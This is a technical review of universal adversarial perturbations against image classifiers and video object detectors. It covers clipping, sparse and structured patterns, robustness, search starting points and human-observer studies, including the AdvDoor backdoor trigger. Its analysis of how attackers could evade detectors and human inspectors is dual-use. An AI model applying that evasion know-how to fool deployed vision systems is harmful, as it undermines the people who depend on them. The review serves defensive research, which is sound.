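The loss is modest for a detector that expects the full pattern. In the Gaussian model, under the simplifying assumption that all pixel values vary equally and independently, having a fifth of a photograph's values at 0 or 255 would lower the detectability index by a tenth. An index of 3 would fall to 2.7, and the hit rate at 5% false alarms would fall from 91% to 85%. Averaging many images still works as long as most of them receive the full change at each pixel.

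These calculations may even exaggerate the attacker's gain, because dark areas contain little natural noise to hide the changes. *Natural Steganography* (2016) describes a method of hiding messages in pictures by imitating camera noise. When the method altered ordinary 8-bit pictures directly, the detector's error rate fell from 42.8% to 18.4%. The paper attributes this to dark regions, where the changes did not look like natural noise. A detector that adjusts to local noise could therefore use dark areas to make up for some of what it loses to clipping.

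### Pixels at 0 and 255 as a clue

Clipping also piles up values at the two ends of the scale. Suppose the values in a dark area are spread evenly from 0 to 20, so that about 5% of them are 0. If a pattern subtracts 10 from half the pixels and adds 10 to the rest, about 26% end up at 0. In an entirely black area, the same pattern lowers the share at 0 from 100% to 50%. Because the number of extreme values could rise or fall, a detector would do better to look for an unnatural mixture of extreme and near-extreme values side by side. This conclusion is derived from the arithmetic of clipping, and no test on universal perturbations supports a detection rate for this method.

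Lindqvist (2021), in *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples*, examined 1,000 clean ImageNet photographs and found that most had pixel values close to both the minimum and the maximum in every colour channel. The presence of extreme values alone is therefore not a useful sign of attack.

Lindqvist proposed the opposite clue, flagging images in which no pixel value comes within 8 levels of either limit. The proposal is based on two standard image-specific attacks that moved the extreme values of ResNet-50 and VGG19 inputs towards the middle of the scale. This shift is probably an artefact. The inputs ran from about −124 to 151 after preprocessing, and the attacks pushed every value towards the interval from 0 to 1, as they would if the attack software's valid range were set to that interval. An attacker with correctly configured software would not leave this trace.

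### Changes in one direction only

A balanced pattern hardly changes a picture's average brightness because its additions and subtractions cancel, but a pattern that can only brighten pixels raises the average wherever it acts. If changes are limited to the range 0 to 10, the balanced pattern above becomes a mixture of 0 and +10, as it does in a black area. This includes a uniform brightening of 5 levels, slightly more than the 4.3 that Deng and Karam's visibility limits allow. To keep the texture at full strength, the attacker would have to double the range to 0 to 20, which would brighten the picture by 10 levels.

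The brightening may be hard for software to detect. If the average brightness of photographs has a standard deviation of 30 levels, a shift of 5 levels has an index of 0.17 and a hit rate of 7%. For a fixed indoor camera with a standard deviation of 2 levels, the same shift has an index of 2.5 and a hit rate of 80%. Halving the strength of the texture halves its index in both settings. All these figures come from the Gaussian model.

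The closest controlled test of one-sided patterns, *Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jain, Dubey and colleagues, 2024), uses hand-drawn shading. It added 12 fixed masks to images from three datasets and measured the loss of accuracy for eight combinations of network and dataset. Two of the masks make changes of the same size at every pixel, but one darkens the whole image while the other darkens one half and brightens the other. The brightness figures below are calculated from the published formulas, before clipping, and the accuracy losses are averages over the eight combinations.

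| Mask | Average size of the change | Shift in average brightness | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth darkening | 70 levels | −70 | 19% |
| Four quadrants, all darker | 80 levels | −80 | 25% |
| Same quadrants, half darker and half brighter | 80 levels | about −3 | 33% |
| Alternating dark and bright stripes | 70 levels | −17 | 74% |

The two-sided version of the quadrant mask did more damage in all eight cases, even though it hardly changed the average brightness. Sign alone may not explain this, since reversing half the mask also creates a sharp edge down the middle of the picture, and the stripes, which have many such edges, did far more harm. The quadrant result fits the idea that a one-sided rule wastes budget on a brightness shift that networks tolerate fairly well. But these masks are about seven times as large as a usual universal perturbation and were not optimised, and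 Jain and colleagues did not test detection.

Narrowing the range in both directions makes an attack less successful. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) presents a universal attack, developed with the help of CLIP, that pushes images towards a chosen label. On CIFAR-10 its success rate was 96.3% with a range of ±32 levels, 92.9% with ±24 and 71.1% with ±16. Volunteers rated nearly all the images at ±16 as normal. At ±32 the changes were largely perceptible, but the volunteers rated only 32.7% of the images as abnormal. An attacker could therefore succeed much more often by accepting changes that people see but mostly don't find suspicious.

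### Changing only a few pixels

Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, limited which pixels could change but let those pixels change by up to the full range. Their method searches for the pattern that most disturbs one of the network's inner layers, and at each step keeps only the entries with the most effect. The final pattern changes 5% of the pixels, about 2,500 in a 224 by 224 picture. They computed each pattern from 256 ImageNet photographs and compared it with a dense pattern of the same family, which could change every pixel by up to 10 levels.

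| Network | Fooling rate, 5% of pixels | Fooling rate, dense pattern |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 94.8% | 35.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 94.6% | 50.1% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 94.4% | 36.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 89.1% | 34.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 85.0% | 27.9% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 52.5% | 26.0% |
| DeiT (vision transformer) | 43.4% | 31.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 15.2% | 13.5% |

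The sparse pattern fooled six of the nine networks on more than half the images. On four of the convolutional networks, it matched the dense pattern by changing between 0.27% and 0.56% of the pixels.

The patterns also transferred to other networks. One computed on ViT fooled ResNet-101 on 98.3% of images, but the two transformers resisted most patterns computed on other networks.

The sparse pattern is larger than the dense one in Euclidean norm. Changing just one colour value by 255 levels at each of 2,509 pixels gives a norm of about 12,800, compared with at most 3,880 for the dense pattern. Clipping reduces this, because a colour value of 100 can rise by only 155. If values are spread evenly over the scale, the norm after clipping is about 7,400, still almost twice the dense maximum. The comparison therefore shows that an attacker gains by accepting a location limit in place of a range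 limit, but not that a sparse pattern fools more images than a dense one of equal size.

### Are fewer but larger changes harder to notice?

*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that researchers often cite sparsity as a desirable property for imperceptible perturbations. But *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) argues that attacks limited only by the number of pixels they change make changes large enough to see with the naked eye.

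Kuvshinova and colleagues argue that damage to a few pixels leaves the meaning of a picture intact, so people would still label it correctly. That is plausible, but a viewer can recognise a dog and also notice coloured dots scattered over it. They did not test either point with viewers. Measuring how well people spot small, conspicuous changes requires experiments with human observers.

Software should detect a few large changes more easily than many small ones, especially when the defender doesn't know the pattern. A Euclidean norm of 2,000 can mean a change of 5.2 levels to all 150,528 values, or of 150 levels to just 178 of them. If a pixel typically differs from its neighbours by about 10 levels, the dense change is about half that difference and blends into the texture, while each sparse change is 15 times that difference. Photographs do contain sharp points of light, but they rarely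 contain 178 scattered at random.

Clipping also helps the defender, because a full-range change sets a value to 0 or 255 regardless of what it was before. The same positions therefore hold the same extreme values in every attacked image. If a given value sits at a particular extreme in 5% of clean photographs, the chance of finding it there in all ten of a set of unrelated clean photographs is about one in ten trillion. A defender could therefore identify the pattern by comparing ten attacked images. This is also a derivation, and it assumes that the attacker reuses one pattern without moving it.

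The limited tests available are consistent with it. *USAD*, the detector that judges a batch of images together, caught image-specific attacks limited to 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels almost every time. Universal attacks of this kind have been studied less. *Probabilistic Iterative Hard Thresholding for Sparse Learning* (2024) reports a universal pattern on handwritten digits that did steadily more damage as more pixels were allowed, but its experiment measures only the classifier's errors.

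A 3 by 3 median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, cut the sparse pattern's fooling rate on EfficientNet-B0 from 37.1% to 17.3%. On DenseNet-161, however, the rate rose from 89.1% to 95.3%, and no window size that Kuvshinova and colleagues tried brought it below 79%. This is surprising because, if the changed pixels were scattered independently, they would form a majority in only about one 3 by 3 window in 30,000, and the filter would remove nearly all of them. Either the changed pixels cluster or the filter itself disrupts DenseNet-161's predictions, and testing the model on filtered clean photographs would show which.

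On ViT, the changed pixels form a nearly regular grid along the borders between the square patches the model divides the image into. This regular spacing should produce sharp peaks in a frequency analysis, which would make the grid a good target for a detector.

### Structured patterns in video

*Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (Jacob, Shao and Kasneci, 2025) restricts the pattern's structure instead of the number of pixels. The attack targets Mask R-CNN, a network that draws boxes around the objects in a picture, and is designed to make those boxes disappear. It adds the same pattern to every frame of a clip, so the pattern is universal for one scene, not for photographs in general.

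The search penalises the pattern's nuclear norm. Any grid of numbers can be written as a sum of simple layers, where all the rows in a layer are multiples of the same row. The nuclear norm adds up the strengths of these layers, so penalising it favours patterns made of few layers. For one colour of a 960 by 440 frame, a single layer can be described with about 1,400 numbers, compared with 422,400 for an unrestricted pattern. A single layer tends to look like bands or a plaid laid over the scene.

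The number of boxes fell to 6% of the original on PETS 2009, a set of surveillance clips, and to 19% on footage of a street crossing. A version built from one layer per colour had a nuclear norm less than half as large, but it left 45% and 42% of the boxes respectively, so the stronger structural limit made the attack much less effective.

The structure replaces conspicuous spots with broad, steady changes. Jacob and colleagues show that an attack penalised for the total of its changes left flickering noise around moving objects. Their own pattern lies mostly in the background and does not move. They call it stealthy based on its mean absolute change per pixel, but this measure ignores how the changes are arranged, and they did not test whether viewers or detection software could detect the pattern. Bands across a plain road could be easier to see than fine noise with the same mean, because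 the eye is more sensitive to medium-coarse patterns than to the finest ones.

The attack assumes a fixed camera, which also affects detection. Frames of one scene share both the background and the pattern, so averaging them can't separate the two. Subtracting a clean frame taken before the attack would remove the background, leaving the pattern and any changes in the light.

### Brightness changes, shifts and rotations

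Image processing between the attacker and the classifier can alter a pattern further. A change of contrast and brightness turns each value x into αx + β. Applied to a perturbed image, it gives

α(x + v) + β = (αx + β) + αv

Changing an attacked image's contrast by a factor α and its brightness by β multiplies the perturbation v by α, but β does not affect it. Brightening the image by 20 levels therefore leaves the perturbation unchanged except where clipping removes it. If the change applies only to the perturbation before it reaches the image, as might happen with a transparent sticker on a lens, the perturbation becomes αv + β, which includes a uniform shift of β.

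Xu and Singh (2024) tested such changes on Inception-v3 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They compared patterns from the 2016 search with "robust" patterns of the same Euclidean norm, which they optimised over many random transformations. The table gives average fooling rates when only the pattern is transformed.

| Transformation of the pattern | 2016 search | Robust pattern |
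|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 91.3% |
| Shift of up to 2 pixels each way | 52.6% | 85.4% |
| Rotation, scaling and contrast, up to 5° or 5% | 44.9% | 82.2% |
| Rotation of up to 20° | 16.3% | 81.3% |
| Smaller shifts, rotations and other changes combined | 13.6% | 75.3% |

Robustness cost about four points when nothing disturbed the pattern, and it saved more than 30 points in every other row.

An ordinary pattern can still fool the network after a defender rotates or shifts incoming images. When Xu and Singh applied the combined transformation to the whole perturbed image, the 2016 pattern succeeded on 75.6% of images and the robust one on 91.7%. The pattern moves with the picture, so the two stay aligned. Some of that success comes from the transformation itself, which changes a few of the network's predictions even without an attack.

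The brightness changes in these tests were tiny. A further experiment applied stronger distortions to a pattern optimised over a mix of colour, spatial and frequency changes. Its fooling rate stayed above 60% in 85% of trials with altered brightness, 90% with altered contrast and 73% with JPEG compression. For a pattern optimised only for shifts, rotations and similar changes, the JPEG figure was 37%. Compression is therefore a weaker defence against an attacker who has planned for a broad range of distortions.

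Robust patterns are especially hard to catch for detectors that compare images with a stored template. The attacker could shift the pattern by a different amount in each image and still fool the classifier on most of them, while a fine texture that has moved by two pixels may no longer match the template. The defender can test every position. Shifts of up to 2 pixels each way give 25 candidates, and in the Gaussian model a pattern with an index of 5 would still have a hit rate of about 98% at 5% false alarms. Rotation and scaling multiply the candidates and lower the hit rate further. Xu and Singh did not run a detector on their patterns, so the 98% figure is only a calculation.

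## The starting point of the search

Many different patterns fool the classifier while staying within the attacker's limits on size, frequency and location. A search ends at one of these patterns, and which one it reaches can depend on the initialisation (the choice of starting pattern), the order of the images, and the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices).

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started from a blank pattern five times, changing only the order of the images, and got five nearly unrelated patterns. A difference between two finished patterns therefore doesn't show that the starting point mattered unless everything else stayed the same.

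### Types of start

| Start | What the search has before its first step |
|---|---|
| Zero | A blank pattern |
| Random noise | Random values, usually spread evenly between −10 and 10 |
| Generator fed with noise | The output of a network that has not yet learned anything |
| Informed by a model | A pattern that already fools another network |
| Artificial image | A texture or other synthetic picture |

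Whether a zero start leaves anything to chance depends on the objective, the quantity that the search tries to raise or lower. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) starts from zero and lowers the cosine similarity between the classifier's outputs with and without the pattern. With a blank pattern, the two outputs are identical, so the similarity is at its maximum of 1 and its gradient is zero. The search could never leave this point in exact arithmetic, but it does in practice, presumably because rounding errors give it a first direction.

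When the search starts from noise, the perturbation is already large, with a Euclidean norm of about 2,240. But *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* reports that such noise changed the predictions of six networks on only 8.4% to 12.9% of images, so its direction is hardly useful.

When a generator network produces the pattern, the search adjusts the network's weights, so the starting point is the initial weights and the random input. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) describes how changing the input gives a diverse set of universal perturbations. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) found that the patterns from two random inputs were distinct but had high structural similarity, a score that compares local brightness, contrast and structure.

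Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, ran a search that started from zero and a generator, using the same objectives and a maximum norm of 10 for both. With the cosine objective, the average fooling rates on three networks were 96.1% for the search and 95.6% for the generator. With another objective, they were 88.3% for the search and 97.9% for the generator. But the generator took each photograph as input and made a different perturbation for it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting point.

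### What the start supplies in data-free attacks

A data-free attack uses no photographs, so its starting point might have more influence on the final pattern. *Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri and Garg, 2017) introduced this approach. The attack starts from uniform noise, feeds the pattern alone to the network, and changes it to make the units in every convolution layer respond as strongly as possible. A pattern with this effect is expected to overwhelm the features of a real photograph too.

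Three later methods refine this idea. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *TRM-UAP*, also start from uniform noise. Their method, truncated ratio maximisation, raises the positive outputs of the convolution layers relative to the negative ones by maximising

Σ log ‖C₊‖ − α Σ log ‖C₋‖

Here C₊ and C₋ are the positive and negative outputs of a layer, and α sets the weight of the negative ones. "Truncated" means the sums leave out the deeper layers, whose features are more specific to one network. The search adds the pattern to artificial images, made of random noise or jigsaws of coloured blocks, and moves from simple images to complex ones. Because the search starts from only random values, any recognisable texture in the final pattern must come from the network and the artificial images.

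Lee and colleagues use the pattern itself as a source of images. Their search starts from uniform noise and repeats these steps:

1. It adds fresh random noise to the current pattern.
2. It crops ten random regions from the result and enlarges each to full size.
3. It rotates, rescales or shuffles each crop.
4. It changes the pattern to produce stronger responses when added to these crops, giving more weight to crops on which it has had little effect.

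Lee and colleagues call the mixture of noise and pattern a "pseudo-semantic prior" because the network recognises different objects in different crops. In one example, the network labelled the whole pattern "safe" and parts of it "brain coral" and "puck". The starting noise shapes both the first pattern and the first crops, so it could also influence later steps. But the prior itself is not a starting point, because it changes as the pattern develops.

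Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, look for weaknesses in the network's weights. Each linear layer amplifies one input direction, vₖ, more than any other. Their method, IntriUAP, computes these directions in advance and then changes the pattern to maximise

Σ |⟨δₖ, vₖ⟩|

where δₖ is the disturbance that reaches layer k and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The directions vₖ are fixed before the search begins. This gives the search strong guidance from the model whatever its first pattern is.

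### Comparisons that isolate the start

Mopuri and Garg kept the same objective but started the search from the finished pattern for VGG-F, a small network, instead of from noise. They did this for three deeper networks. The table compares the two starting points before the search. The figures for noise come from the 2018 paper, and the last column shows the result of the search from noise.

| Network | Noise, before the search | VGG-F pattern, before the search | After a search from noise |
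|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 10.3% | 38.6% | 56.4% |
| VGG-16 | 8.6% | 39.3% | 47.1% |
| VGG-19 | 8.4% | 39.2% | 43.6% |

Starting from the VGG-F pattern raised the initial fooling rates by 28 to 31 points, but the final rates by only 2.25 to 2.49 points. More than nine tenths of the initial advantage disappeared during the search.

Random variation could explain some of the remaining gain. Over five runs of truncated ratio maximisation, the standard deviation of the fooling rate was between 0.04 and 0.35 points on the network used in the search. For Lee and colleagues' method, it ranged from 0.1 points on VGG-19 to 1.7 on ResNet-152. Each run presumably had different starting noise as well as different artificial images or crops. If so, the particular noise drawn has little effect on the fooling rate, at least on most of these networks.

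Two studies of adversarial patches compared several starting points. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) attacked object detectors with patches that started from black, white, grey, uniform noise or normally distributed noise. None had a clear advantage in the end, although patches that started from normally distributed noise converged faster. *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out* (2020) trained six patches that differed only in their starting point, including Gaussian noise and solid white. The strongest started from a texture built from examples that were hard for the model.

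These results are compatible because only the check-out study included starting points that contained information about the model. A patch can also keep its starting texture, since its pixels can take any valid value. An image-wide pattern can change each pixel by at most 10 levels in either direction, so it may keep less of an informed starting point.

### Comparisons that change something else

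Several larger effects attributed to initialisation have a different cause. Yan and Tian list three "initialisations" for IntriUAP, with these fooling rates:

| Network | Range prior | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91.6% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 60.4% | 45.6% | 47.8% |
| VGG-16 | 93.4% | 80.4% | 86.0% |
| VGG-19 | 92.1% | 81.6% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 65.5% | 48.0% | 50.5% |

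The range prior is an artificial image with the average colour of ImageNet photographs and a realistic range of values. This image and the others in the table are almost certainly backgrounds to which the search adds the pattern, so the differences of up to 17 points are not evidence that the starting pattern is very important. The table's heading is "initial data", which the algorithm lists separately from the initial perturbation. The values of the uniform noise also support this reading. They lie between 0.40 and 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 102 to 153 grey levels. If the noise were the starting pattern, clipping it to the budget of 10 would turn every value into +10, which would only brighten the image evenly.

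Background images matter. Zhang and colleagues kept the zero start and changed only the artificial background images. The average fooling rate over five networks was 61.4% with uniform noise, 67.9% with Gaussian noise and 84.1% with jigsaws of varying fineness. Lee and colleagues also got higher fooling rates when they replaced random noise with crops of the developing pattern. Both of their versions start the search from the same kind of noise.

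As Chaubey and colleagues describe the PD-UA method, its search starts from a texture image and its objective also rewards reproducing that texture, so its results can't show the effect of the starting image alone. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) objects that a fixed texture may conflict with the pattern that the search would otherwise form. For example, circles might suit a pattern that resembles an animal, because they look like eyes, but they might hinder other patterns.

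### Saturation at the bound

As a search strengthens a pattern, more of its values reach the limit of 10. Clipping then removes any further increase in these values. *Generalizable Data-free Objective* calls this saturation. To counter it, the paper's method measures the share of values at the limit after every step and halves the whole pattern when that share almost stops growing. Truncated ratio maximisation and Lee and colleagues' method use the same check.

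Halving also weakens what remains of the starting values. A starting value of 8 that the search never changes falls to 0.5 after four halvings, while the search can rebuild the parts that help its objective. This may help explain why starting from different random noise leads to such similar fooling rates.

Saturation raises the pattern's energy. If the values below the limit are spread evenly, the Euclidean norm of a 224 by 224 colour pattern depends on the share at the limit as follows:

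| Share of values at ±10 | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|
| Almost none, as in a noise start | 2,240 |
| 50% | 3,170 |
| 90% | 3,750 |

How the search enforces the bound may matter more here than where it starts. The zero-start algorithm in Weng and colleagues' comparison rescales the whole pattern after each step so that its largest value is 10. This usually leaves only a few values at the limit, whereas clipping can leave a large share of them there.

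### How the start could affect detection

The starting point could change the texture or strength of the final pattern. In the Gaussian model, increasing the norm from 2,240 to 3,170 without changing the direction would raise the detectability index by 41%. Noise left over from the start could also affect detectability, though a zero start leaves none. Suppose that a start leaves an amplitude of 1 in each of 100 fine components where photographs have a standard deviation of 2. For a defender who knows that noise, the index from these components alone would be √(100 × ¼), or 5. If the attacker draws new noise for every search, the defender loses this advantage.

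All of this is inference. Researchers have measured saturation during the search, and Lee and colleagues show pictures of patterns changing as the search proceeds. But neither they nor Yan and Tian compare the energy, frequency content or share of saturated values of patterns that differ only in their starting point, and neither group reports scores from detectors or human viewers.

Starting the search from a different point could also produce a pattern that a detector has never learned to recognise. There is strong evidence that patterns differ, but Akhtar and colleagues' results with dissimilar test patterns showed that detectors don't necessarily miss them. Their rectifier did fail on data-free patterns, but this can't be attributed to the starting point, because the search for those patterns also used a different objective and no photographs.

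Different patterns can have much the same effect on a classifier. Zhang and colleagues computed five patterns for VGG-16 in separate runs. Each pattern failed to change the classifier's label for between 1,282 and 1,438 of 50,000 images, and any two patterns failed on at least 1,028 of the same images. If the failures were independent, two patterns would share only about 36.

The choice of images seems to strongly influence the perturbation's effect. When Zhang and colleagues used photographs from a single class, repeated runs usually pushed most images towards the same wrong label, and changing the class changed that label. A detector that responds to activity inside the network, like TwinNet, might therefore be less affected by a change of starting point than one that examines pixels. This is also inference, since all these searches started from zero and the team did not run a detector.

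### A controlled test

A proper test would vary only the start and keep the model, objective, budget and set of images the same. It could compare six starts: zero, uniform noise, Gaussian noise, an untrained generator's output, another network's finished pattern and a jigsaw image. Each start would be scaled to fit the budget, and every search would change the pixels directly and use the same rule to stay within the budget.

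Forty runs from each of the six starts would give 240 patterns. Zhang and colleagues' search takes about a minute per pattern on one graphics processor, so this would take about four hours. All six starts should use the same 40 image orders. Further runs pairing each of ten noise draws with the same ten image orders would separate the effect of the noise from that of the order.

The number of patterns matters more than the number of photographs. If a detector's hit rate varies between patterns with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two starting points has a standard error of 6.3 points with five independent runs per starting point and 2.2 points with 40. Only the larger test could reliably detect a difference of 5 or 6 points.

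For every run, the researchers should report:

- the fooling rate on new images, after a fixed number of steps and again at a common target rate, because some starts may only speed up the search
- the Euclidean norm, the share of values at the bound and the energy in each frequency band
- the hit rate, at a 5% false alarm rate, of one detector trained only on zero-start patterns and another trained on all six types, with separate patterns for testing
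- how often people notice the pattern, both beside the original photograph and without it.

The experiment should also test the detectors on copies of the patterns scaled down to the same Euclidean norm. If the differences in hit rate between starts disappear, the start affected detection mainly through the pattern's size. If they remain for the detector trained on zero-start patterns but not for the one trained on all six types, the cause is that the first detector wasn't trained on patterns from the other starts, and a defender could fix this by adding patterns from more starts to the training set.

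## What human observers notice

Most claims that a perturbation is invisible rest on example pictures that the attack's designers chose and judged themselves. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu and colleagues tested such claims with human observers. They ran 20 attacks on six image collections and gathered 30,369 judgements from 1,526 completed questionnaires.

Ten of the attacks alter an image to fool an ordinary classifier, and ten also tamper with the classifier itself. Some attacks have more than one version, so there were 23 settings in all. The six image collections were ImageNet photographs, CIFAR-10's tiny photographs, traffic signs and three sets of digits.

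### Three viewing conditions

Each questionnaire contained 20 items and put the viewer in one of three positions:

- Beside the original: viewers saw a clean image next to a second one and said whether the two looked identical. In a tenth of the pairs they were identical. This is the position of someone who owns the original dataset and suspects that a copy has been altered.
- With clean examples: viewers saw three clean images from a collection, then marked 20 other images from it as benign or suspicious. An inspector who knows roughly what the data should look like is in this position.
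- Without examples: viewers did the same task with nothing to refer to, like someone who has downloaded a model and its data from a stranger.

| Condition | Judgements | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Detectability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the original | 9,991 | 75.9% | 5.23% | 2.3 |
| With clean examples | 10,209 | 62.2% | 12.46% | 1.5 |
| Without examples | 10,169 | 67.9% | 23.70% | 1.2 |

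The last column is calculated from the two before it. It treats the viewers as a detector that flags an image when some inner impression of oddness passes a threshold:

d = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The result is rough because it pools easy attacks with hard ones, and cautious viewers with those quick to call an image altered. But it measures how well people can tell altered images from clean ones separately from how readily they call an image altered.

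### More alarms without better judgement

The viewers without examples had a hit rate almost six points higher than the viewers with examples, although Liu and colleagues had expected those without examples to do worst. Liu and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the common assumption that adversarial images easily go unnoticed by novices who have never seen the dataset.

Viewers without examples had a higher hit rate, but their false alarm rate was also nearly double, at 23.70% compared with 12.46%. This suggests that they flagged more images of both kinds rather than detecting perturbations better. At the same false alarm rate, the sensitivity index of 1.5 for viewers with examples implies a hit rate of about 77%, well above the 68% for viewers without them.

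The difference matters when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 images were altered, viewers with examples would flag 62 of the altered images and about 1,230 clean ones. Viewers without examples would flag 68 altered images and about 2,350 clean ones, which is six more correct detections but over 1,100 more false alarms.

The attacks ranked almost the same from least to most noticeable in both conditions, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Removing the examples therefore seems to have changed how suspicious people were but hardly affected which attacks looked odd to them.

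Some clean images look odd enough that people mistake them for perturbed ones. MNIST-M, which puts handwritten digits on scraps of photographs, had false alarm rates of 30.3% with examples and 48.8% without. On ImageNet the rate stayed below 5.5% in every condition. If each collection supplied the same number of clean images, the other four must have averaged about 10% with examples and 22% without, so MNIST-M was not the only reason false alarms rose without examples. People evidently can learn from three examples that a blurred house number is normal for its collection, but they don't need examples to recognize ordinary photographs as normal.

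### Looking different and looking wrong

One of the attacks, an Instagram colour filter, was much easier to notice when viewers could compare the filtered image with the original. They spotted it in 98.6% of these pairs but flagged only 33% to 39% of filtered images shown alone. Although the filter changes the whole picture, the result looks like any other filtered photograph.

WaNet, which bends the image slightly, was even harder to detect. Its hit rate was 17.8% with clean examples and 32.6% without, only five and nine points above the respective false alarm rates. The hit rate was 28.5% when the original was shown beside the altered image, well above the 5.23% false alarm rate. So some people could see the bending when they could compare the image with the original, but almost nobody could otherwise.

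Conspicuous patches gained nothing from the absence of the original. Viewers noticed one square patch about 99% of the time in all three conditions.

A typical universal perturbation falls between the filter and the patch. It covers the whole image, but its texture doesn't resemble anything a photographer would add. An inspector who has only the altered image may still find it suspicious if the texture is strong enough to see.

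### The one universal perturbation in the study

Liu and colleagues describe only one of their 20 attacks, AdvDoor, as a universal adversarial perturbation. It is targeted and serves as a backdoor trigger.

A backdoor trigger is a pattern that makes a tampered classifier give the attacker's chosen label. The attacker tampers with the classifier during training, typically by adding images that carry both the pattern and that label. The classifier still works normally on images without the trigger, so a routine accuracy test won't reveal the tampering. An ordinary universal perturbation doesn't require access to training, because it exploits a weakness the classifier already has. AdvDoor combines the two to make the backdoor harder for software to detect. The attacker first finds a universal pattern that pushes images towards the chosen label, then trains the classifier to respond to it.

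AdvDoor described its pattern as small and imperceptible. Liu and colleagues grouped it with two other backdoor attacks that use image-wide noise, and viewers noticed attacks in this group roughly 70% to 80% of the time. For attacks that fit their noise to each image and do not alter the classifier, viewers noticed the changes an average of 62.0% of the time when they saw the original alongside, and 49.4% when they saw clean examples.

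These figures do not show that universal patterns are easier to see than image-specific ones, because the backdoor patterns were also stronger. The published mean squared errors give the typical change per pixel value:

| Perturbation | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|
| AdvDoor | 10.6 levels |
| The other two backdoors in its category | 6.9 and 11.0 levels |
| Image-specific attacks with a budget of 8 | 5.9 to 7.7 levels |
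| Carlini–Wagner attack, which seeks the smallest change | 1.9 levels |
| Universal patterns from the 2016 search | 5.2 to 7.3 levels |

No pattern with a maximum norm of 10 could reach AdvDoor's 10.6. According to Liu and colleagues, such backdoors need more noise than it takes to fool an untouched classifier because the network must learn the weak noise as a prominent feature.

The 70% to 80% range therefore describes three rather strong backdoors, only one of them universal, and can't be generalised to all universal perturbations. The patterns from the 2016 search are about as strong as the image-specific noise with a budget of 8, so the hit rates for that noise are probably a better guide to how visible the patterns are. The comparison is still uncertain because universal patterns often contain swirls and repeated shapes, which could make them easier to recognise than noise of the same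 strength.

### Plain backgrounds

Software measures of the change gave similar results on all six datasets, but human judgements differed between them. With clean examples to refer to, viewers found noise harder to spot in ImageNet photographs, which are full of detail, than in computer-generated digits on clean backgrounds. On those digits, most attacks of every kind looked suspicious. Liu and colleagues say noise is most visible against blue skies and white walls.

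The likely reason is masking, in which texture hides small changes. A shift of 8 levels in a pixel's value is hard to notice in foliage, where neighbouring pixels may already differ by 20 or 30, but it stands out in a clear sky.

A universal perturbation can't avoid plain areas as an image-specific one can, so it will eventually cover one, such as a sky, where it is easier to notice. Suppose an inspector has a 10% chance of noticing it in any one image, and the chances are independent. After 20 attacked images, the inspector has an 88% chance of having noticed it at least once. False alarms accumulate too, and at 5% per image an inspector would have a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 20 clean images. But the inspector can then compare the flagged images, and only a real universal perturbation will show the same texture in all of them. Liu and colleagues asked for a verdict on each image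 separately, so their hit rates don't include this advantage.

### Image size and enlargement

Small trigger patches were harder to see in large images. A 4 by 4 pixel trigger covers 1.6% of a 32 by 32 image but only 0.03% of a 224 by 224 image. Attacks that transform the whole image, including WaNet, were also harder to notice in larger images.

The questionnaire, however, enlarged the small images to four times their width and height and shrank the ImageNet photographs to 200 by 200 pixels. Both changes affect how visible fine noise is.

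Deng and Karam's vision model suggests that enlarging a picture makes much fainter noise visible. If each pixel becomes a 4 by 4 square, the finest wave in a block falls to 5.1 cycles per degree, close to the eye's peak sensitivity, and its just-noticeable difference drops to about a ninth. Shrinking the ImageNet pictures has the opposite effect, because it averages neighbouring pixels and removes some of the fine noise.

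Part of the difference between photographs and digits may therefore come from how the images were displayed, not from their content. Plain backgrounds may plausibly have an effect too, but testing this properly would require images of the same size, shown at the same scale.

### A budget of 8

Liu and colleagues set a maximum norm of 8 for the attacks that need a budget, and they conclude that image-wide noise of this strength is generally noticeable. This challenges research on universal perturbations, where budgets of 10 or more are normal and the perturbations are often called "imperceptible".

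When viewers could not see the original image, they missed image-specific noise in about half of their judgements. That figure includes the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose changes are far smaller than those of the other attacks. When the original was shown alongside, viewers noticed the Carlini–Wagner attack in 23.3% of pairs, compared with an average of about 67% for the other eight image-specific noise attacks.

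The study used one budget, so it cannot show at what strength the noise becomes visible. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) describes an experiment better suited to that question. In it, 68 people examined increasingly altered versions of three photographs and submitted the first one that looked different from the original. They did this for ten patterns of change, two of them adversarial. This method measures each viewer's threshold directly and can show whether it depends on the pattern.

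### Students looking for attacks

The participants were senior undergraduates and graduate students in computer science at three institutions. Liu and colleagues chose them because they resemble the people who administer such systems. Some already knew about adversarial attacks. The general public might do worse, and people who check images for a living might do better.

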